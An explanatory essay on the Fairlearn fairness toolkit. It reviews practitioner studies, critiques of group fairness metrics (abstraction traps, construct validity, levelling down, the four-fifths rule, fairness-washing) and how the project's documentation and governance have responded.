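All participants received a brief from an imaginary hospital that wanted to cut costs and to know whether machine learning could predict which patients would return within 30 days. The 20 experienced participants could use their usual toolkit. The 10 newcomers first worked without a toolkit, then took a tutorial on either Fairlearn or AIF360 and worked on a second problem, predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

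Before the tutorial, the newcomers didn't think unprompted about whether the model's outputs would be fair. Afterwards they discussed possible unfairness, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and began to suggest remedies. The toolkits seemed to make no difference to how people thought about other questions of harm, such as whether the hospital should use a model for this purpose at all.

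Some of the improvement may have come from the interview. No group did both tasks without a tutorial, so Balayn and colleagues couldn't separate the toolkit's effect from that of spending two hours answering questions about harm. One newcomer said the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had.

Less encouragingly, some participants took the toolkits at face value. They ran every available metric without asking what each one meant, or declared a model satisfactory once an arbitrarily chosen metric reached a certain value. Six of the ten newcomers did this, as did four of the nine participants with some fairness experience and two of the eleven most experienced. Experience seems to help, although the groups are small and people who already think critically about fairness may be the ones who stay in the field.

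How people had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly from code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. All ten participants who had more contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged their choices by the use case. One participant's company invited a Fairlearn developer to run workshops, and took away the message that code doesn't help people who don't understand what they are doing.

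Fairlearn's documentation contains warnings of this kind, but Balayn and colleagues observed that practitioners don't always seem to take them into account. They suggested pop-up warnings, checks that users are paying attention to possible harms, and training before first use. Users could come to treat any of these as a formality, a risk that Balayn and colleagues acknowledge for toolkits in general. Their evidence supports workshops and conversations more than pop-ups.

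Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference in how Fairlearn and AIF360 users thought about harms. The checkbox problem therefore doesn't seem peculiar to Fairlearn's design, and switching toolkits probably wouldn't fix it. The researchers recruited partly through the toolkits' own chat channels, so their experienced participants may have been more engaged than typical users.

Much of what participants described was outside any library's control. Many employers set no requirements about harm, gave nobody clear responsibility for it and allowed little time to investigate. Several participants did the work as volunteers, and the people who had commissioned a model often had the final say on whether to release it.

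One participant also doubted that a company could publicly admit to using a postprocessing method that flips some of a model's outputs, because people would see it as adding bias. Cruz and Hardt's benchmarks favoured postprocessing, but they didn't measure whether a company would be willing to defend the method to its customers.

### What the project has done

Fairlearn has responded to problems like these mainly by teaching users. The project has set learning objectives, published example notebooks based on realistic uses, and added explanations to the user guide. In its *Fairness in Machine Learning* guide, for instance, the project asks users to consider a system's sociotechnical context, meaning the people and institutions around it as well as its algorithms, and introduces ideas from social science for questioning what a data set really measures.

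The notebooks may do more good than the text. If most users copy example code, as they did in the think-aloud sessions, they will pick up its approach and may skip the surrounding text. A notebook that begins with a realistic decision and the people it affects at least gives them a better example to copy. People who learn from textbook data sets with a ready-made yes-or-no outcome learn to look for yes-or-no problems, which is roughly what the five participants with regression problems did.

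The studies probably had some influence on this material, since Dudík co-wrote one of them and commented on another, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The studies also can't settle whether the teaching works, because Balayn and colleagues recruited their participants between April and June 2022 and Wesley Deng and colleagues first released their paper that May. Version 0.9 of Fairlearn, which the *Fairness in Machine Learning* guide accompanies, didn't come out until 2023.

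Fairlearn once had an interactive dashboard for exploring a model's results. Participants in the think-aloud sessions liked it, but Wesley Deng and colleagues noted that it was "no longer being developed". Users can still write code to produce tables and charts from MetricFrame.

That suits data scientists better than the people they report to. Experienced participants in Balayn and colleagues' study used toolkits partly to communicate with others, and one said this was how business colleagues who couldn't code could connect with the topic. Those colleagues often decide whether a model goes into use, so losing the dashboard may matter more than its place in the library suggests.

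### Keeping the library going

Writing notebooks, answering questions and maintaining a dashboard all take people's time, and many fairness tools don't get enough of it. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for signs of community engagement and maintenance. Developers engaged with the projects in various ways, but some projects were much better maintained than others.

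*Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) reports that only 32% of 62 open-source fairness tools, or about 20, had been actively maintained in the previous year. Half of those could both detect and reduce bias, as Fairlearn can. An abandoned toolkit soon stops working with current versions of the libraries used with it, so practitioners have far fewer usable options than the published lists suggest.

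Fairlearn is among the tools still maintained, with a new version released in June 2026, eight years after its first. Recent versions have removed some of the technical limits that benchmark researchers had run into. The needs that Holstein and colleagues recorded are harder to meet with a software release, because a team that lacks demographic data, or has too few essays from the relevant schools, needs permission or money to collect more.

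## Can group metrics and toolkits make unfair systems look fair?

A toolkit can compute a metric correctly and still give its users the false confidence that Lee and Singh warned about. Critics have argued that fairness metrics leave out much of what makes a decision fair, that people mistake a good score for legal compliance, and that companies can use these scores to improve their reputations. The evidence is much stronger for some of these criticisms than for others.

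### What the metrics leave out

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that fairness is a property of a whole social system, such as a court or a labour market, and that researchers are wrong to treat it as a property of a model. They described five ways of making this mistake, which they called traps.

The framing trap is to model only part of the system. In many US courts, software scores a defendant's risk but a judge decides whether to release them, so a guarantee about racial disparity in the scores extends to release decisions only if judges follow the scores. Suppose the bank's model selects 45 older and 45 younger applicants, and a loan officer then overrules 15 of the approvals for younger people. The bank lends to 45 older and 30 younger applicants, but the parity difference of the model's predictions is still zero.

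People fall into the portability trap when they reuse a tool in a setting where fairness means something else. Selbst and colleagues cited a well-regarded paper on building a "fair wrapper" around any classifier as a stand-out example of portable design. That description fits the reductions approach, which its inventors promoted as working with any base learner.

The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, but a metric computed from outcomes would be the same in both cases. The ripple effect trap is to ignore how people change their behaviour in response to a new tool. For instance, judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous. The solutionism trap is to overlook the possibility that the best solution involves no technology.

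Selbst and colleagues argued from examples and earlier studies of technology, so their paper doesn't show how often any of this happens. They also warned that developers may assume a system is fair because it includes a mathematical definition of fairness, and then stop looking for problems. Some participants in Balayn and colleagues' study did much the same.

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Jacobs and Wallach traced many harms to an earlier step, the choice of what to measure. (Wallach also co-wrote the 2018 reductions paper.) Researchers can't directly observe constructs such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They have to infer them from things they can observe, and what they measure may not match the construct. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, for example, measured income over a rolling one-month period. If a claimant received monthly salaries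 of £1,000 on March 30 and April 29, the system could treat them as earning £2,000 a month and cut their benefits.

A model can score perfectly on a fairness metric even when the labels used to compute it lack construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants, with 50 good workers in each group, and trains a model on managers' ratings. The managers rate the men correctly, but they are biased against women and rate only 40 of them as good, all of whom are good workers. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly has an equalized odds difference of zero against those ratings. But it selects all 50 good men and only 40 of the 50 good women, so its true positive rates for actual good workers are 1.00 and 0.80. The employer can't compute that gap because nobody recorded who the good workers were.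 The employer could still measure a demographic parity difference of 0.10, but might cite the ratings to justify it.

Jacobs and Wallach considered fairness itself a construct whose meaning people dispute. On their account, arguments over which parity criterion to use are really arguments about values. Putting these arguments in mathematical terms makes them harder to follow for the people the system is most likely to affect.

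### Equal because one group lost out

Parity criteria compare groups with each other and ignore how well any of them is doing. The bank could reach demographic parity in several ways:

| Older applicants selected | Younger applicants selected | Parity difference | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0 | 1 |
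| 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows what philosophers call levelling down. In it, 30 older applicants lose their loans and no younger applicant gains one, yet the score is as good as if the bank had doubled its lending to younger applicants.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explained why fairness methods tend to close at least part of the gap between groups by lowering the better-off one. These methods look for parity with the smallest loss of accuracy. Changing the predictions the model is least sure of adds the least error, and each further change reaches cases where the model is more confident. Suppose the first change in a group adds one unit of expected error, the second adds two, and so on. Raising the younger group by 30 would add 465 units. Raising it by 15 and lowering the older group by 15 would add only 240,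 so the algorithm splits the changes between the two groups.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's own quick-start code, which uses exponentiated gradient to train decision trees on US income data. They ran it three times, once each to equalise selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates, and allowed deeper trees so that the models could tell the groups apart. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. An AIF360 example gave the same result. The researchers don't consider this a design flaw in either toolkit, because it follows from requiring equality when choosing a model.

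Whether lowering one group's figure to reach parity does harm depends on what the model allocates. If the bank has money for only 90 loans, going from 60 and 30 to 45 and 45 moves 15 loans from one group to the other. But suppose a cancer screening system finds 80 of 100 cancers in white patients and 60 of 100 in Black patients, and doctors can raise the lower figure to 70 before false alarms become intolerable. Lowering the white patients' figure to 70 as well would produce parity, but ten more cancers would be missed and no Black patient would benefit.

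Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit runs alone don't show whether the losses were avoidable. They also see parity metrics as a useful warning sign, and object mainly to using them to decide which model to deploy. For that, they propose minimum rates, such as a requirement to find at least 70% of cancers in every group. (All three later worked on OxonFair, the rival toolkit.)

When a model can't tell which group people belong to, the algorithm has no reliable way to raise one group's results and lower the other's, so it may even reach parity by making everyone worse off. This could affect exponentiated gradient, because its finished models can work without the sensitive feature.

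### How Fairlearn's guide has changed

Fairlearn's developers have conceded most of these points in writing, some of them early on. Bird and colleagues conceded that nobody can fully "debias" a system. They also wrote in Microsoft's 2020 white paper that no software tool will "solve" fairness, and they put justice and due process outside Fairlearn's scope. In the *Mitigations* guide, Fairlearn's maintainers say that their algorithms guarantee how close a metric gets to zero, but warn that "this does not mean that the results are fair".

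The maintainers have expanded the user guide's chapter on fairness considerably since Fairlearn 0.5.0. By version 0.7.0, they had added a glossary based on Jacobs and Wallach's paper. They then added an account of the five traps and, most recently, a section on stakeholders, the people who use a system or could be harmed by it.

| Version of the guide | Harms it describes | What the maintainers had added |
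|---|---|---|
| 0.5.0 | Withheld opportunities; worse service | |
| 0.7.0 | The same two | Construct validity |
| A later version | Also stereotyping and erasure | The five abstraction traps |
| Current | The same four | Identifying stakeholders |

Some of these ideas were older. The maintainers already avoided the words "bias" and "debiasing" in version 0.5.0, and the white paper had described stereotyping and the erasure of groups in 2020. The software has changed less than the text in this respect. The maintainers still describe Fairlearn as most applicable to withheld opportunities and worse service, because these harms are the easiest to measure.

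Fairlearn has a partial answer to levelling down. Its algorithms support bounded group loss, a constraint that caps the average error in each group. Making a group worse off does not help meet the cap, so the constraint is similar to a minimum rate. The guide for version 0.5.0 already included it, well before the criticism. The parity difference alone shows an improvement, but MetricFrame also shows each group's rate, so a user who compares results before and after mitigation can see that the older applicants' rate fell from 0.60 to 0.30.

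### Mistaking a score for a legal finding

US regulators have a rule of thumb for hiring called the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, or unintentional discrimination. In 2015 computer scientists turned the rule into a metric and named it "disparate impact", after the body of law on such discrimination. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argued that the metric misrepresents both the law and the rule.

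The regulation itself has exceptions in both directions. An employer who selects 60% of 10,000 men and 51% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.85 and passes, but regulators may still object because a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. An employer who selects six of ten men and four of ten women has a ratio of 0.67 and fails, though the groups are too small for the difference to mean much.

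The four-fifths rule counts for even less in court, where statistical significance carries more weight. Plaintiffs need a suitable comparison population, an appropriate statistical test and evidence that the practice caused the disparity. The employer can then argue that the practice was necessary for the business, and the availability of a less discriminatory alternative may also matter. Regulators use the four-fifths rule only for employment.

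The metric also compares a minority's selection rate with the majority's, whereas regulators compare each group's rate with the highest group's. If an employer selects 30% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the metric is 2.0, which would not be flagged, but the regulators' ratio is 0.5. Watkins and colleagues concluded that a more faithful version would divide the lowest group's rate by the highest. Fairlearn's demographic parity ratio does this.

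They surveyed seven toolkits, and Fairlearn was the only one that didn't suggest an 80% threshold. They commended its developers for this, and for not naming a metric after disparate impact. Aequitas, another open-source toolkit, made the most extensive use of the threshold, applying it to other metrics too, such as false positive rates, and giving a "pass" to models that met it.

Fairlearn had little to correct in response to this criticism, because its guide for version 0.5.0 already avoided the legal term "protected attribute". In 2023 Weerts and colleagues explained that Fairlearn's documentation avoids legal terminology because fairness in AI is related to anti-discrimination law but distinct from it, citing Watkins and colleagues.

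Leaving a threshold out of Fairlearn didn't stop everyone from using one, though. Watkins and colleagues found a tutorial by a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took the 80% figure from AIF360 instead. One tutorial can't show how common this is, but it suggests that some users want a pass mark badly enough to take one from another toolkit.

In a thesis on the EU's AI Act, Deman (2026) argues that the act is best understood as product-safety regulation, which deals with bias through technical obligations. Discrimination is still assessed under the EU's separate non-discrimination law, so a company could meet its technical duties and still have discriminated.

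### Choosing a flattering metric

Fairness-washing is the use of fairness metrics, tools or language to make a system or company look fairer than it is. A company can do this with accurate numbers. The original loan model, which selects 60 older applicants and 30 younger ones, makes ten mistakes in each group, so the bank could truthfully advertise that the model is 90% accurate for both groups. But all ten mistakes about older applicants are loans to people who would default, while all ten about younger applicants are refusals of people who would have repaid.

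In a well-known dispute, journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had different error rates for different groups. Selbst and colleagues recount that its maker, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair because it was equally accurate across groups. People can sincerely disagree about which metric matters, so this reply doesn't prove bad faith, but it does show how easily a company can find a metric that supports its side.

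*Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a way to test language models for unfairness, warns that companies "might only audit metrics where they perform well". *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that audits and press investigations reward platforms for merely appearing fair, and that platforms can alter their models' outputs to create that appearance.

Balayn and Gürses (2021) made a broader criticism in *Beyond Debiasing*, a report for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi). According to EDRi's summary, *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, promoting technical debiasing as the main remedy risks vastly underestimating the social and political problems that AI can cause. Computer Weekly reported in *AI cannot be regulated by technical measures alone* that Balayn and Gürses wanted regulation to address the imbalance of power between those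 who deploy AI and those subject to it. That imbalance could remain even if a toolkit worked perfectly.

These critiques are warnings and arguments about incentives, and this literature contains no clear case of a company using Fairlearn for fairness-washing. The closest example is the data scientist's borrowed threshold, which was not intended to mislead anyone. The lack of clear cases is only weak reassurance, because a company that picks a flattering metric has no reason to publish the others.

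Not using fairness metrics at all may be the more common problem. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners, of whom only two or three used explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied instead on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, which hides the problem in the loan example.

### Who benefits from the toolkit?

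Publishing a toolkit can also improve a company's reputation. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong, Madaio and Merrill examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them made wholly or partly by technology companies. They found that many toolkits describe ethics as a social matter but mostly support technical work by individual developers. Fairlearn was one of their examples. They also found that toolkits recommend involving the people a system affects without explaining how, and offer little help to developers whose managers don't want to listen. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) similarly describes industry toolkits as often presenting ethical practice as box-ticking.

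Wong and colleagues credited Fairlearn's guide with defining unfairness by the harm it does to people, whereas some toolkits promote ethics as a way to protect or grow the business. Madaio, one of Wong's co-authors, was also a Fairlearn maintainer, which makes their praise a little less independent and their criticism harder to dismiss as hostile.

The toolkits were collected in 2021, so the study didn't assess the guide's current section on stakeholders. That section covers people who never use a system but could be harmed by it, such as customers whose payments a fraud detector wrongly blocks. It mostly explains who stakeholders are and offers little on how to involve them or what to do if they object.

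Fairlearn's move to independent governance in 2021 weakens the charge that it serves Microsoft's image, but the separation was far from complete. When Weerts and colleagues described the project in 2023, four of its six maintainers listed Microsoft as an affiliation, although one of them, Madaio, had since moved to Google. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox still builds on Fairlearn and has taken over its old dashboard, according to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*.

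Weerts and colleagues also wrote that helping practitioners may sometimes mean "advocating for not deploying the system at all". That advice would not help a company that only wanted approval for its system. But a data scientist who only runs the library's code won't see the advice, and may have no say over deployment anyway.

### Can warnings prevent misuse?

Fairlearn's maintainers have kept adding warnings. The current FAQ, unlike the early one, has an entry for users who have trained a mitigated model, checked all the metrics and want to know whether they are finished. The maintainers tell these users to monitor the model in use and check whether the harms are the ones they expected.

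Such good advice helps people who read it, but some of the practitioners in the earlier studies overlooked the warnings or copied example code. For these users, the software's output matters more than the guide. Leaving out the 80% threshold was a stronger response than a paragraph about its limits would have been, because users who wanted a pass mark had to look for one elsewhere. The maintainers could treat levelling down similarly by making every mitigation example print each group's rates before and after mitigation, so that people who copied the code would see which groups had lost out.

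Deliberate fairness-washing is a different problem, because a company that chooses a metric to make its system look fair already knows that metrics can mislead. Fairlearn's maintainers give the software away and can't control which results a company publishes. Outside auditors could choose the metrics instead, but they would need a way to check that the outputs a company shows them are the ones its customers get.
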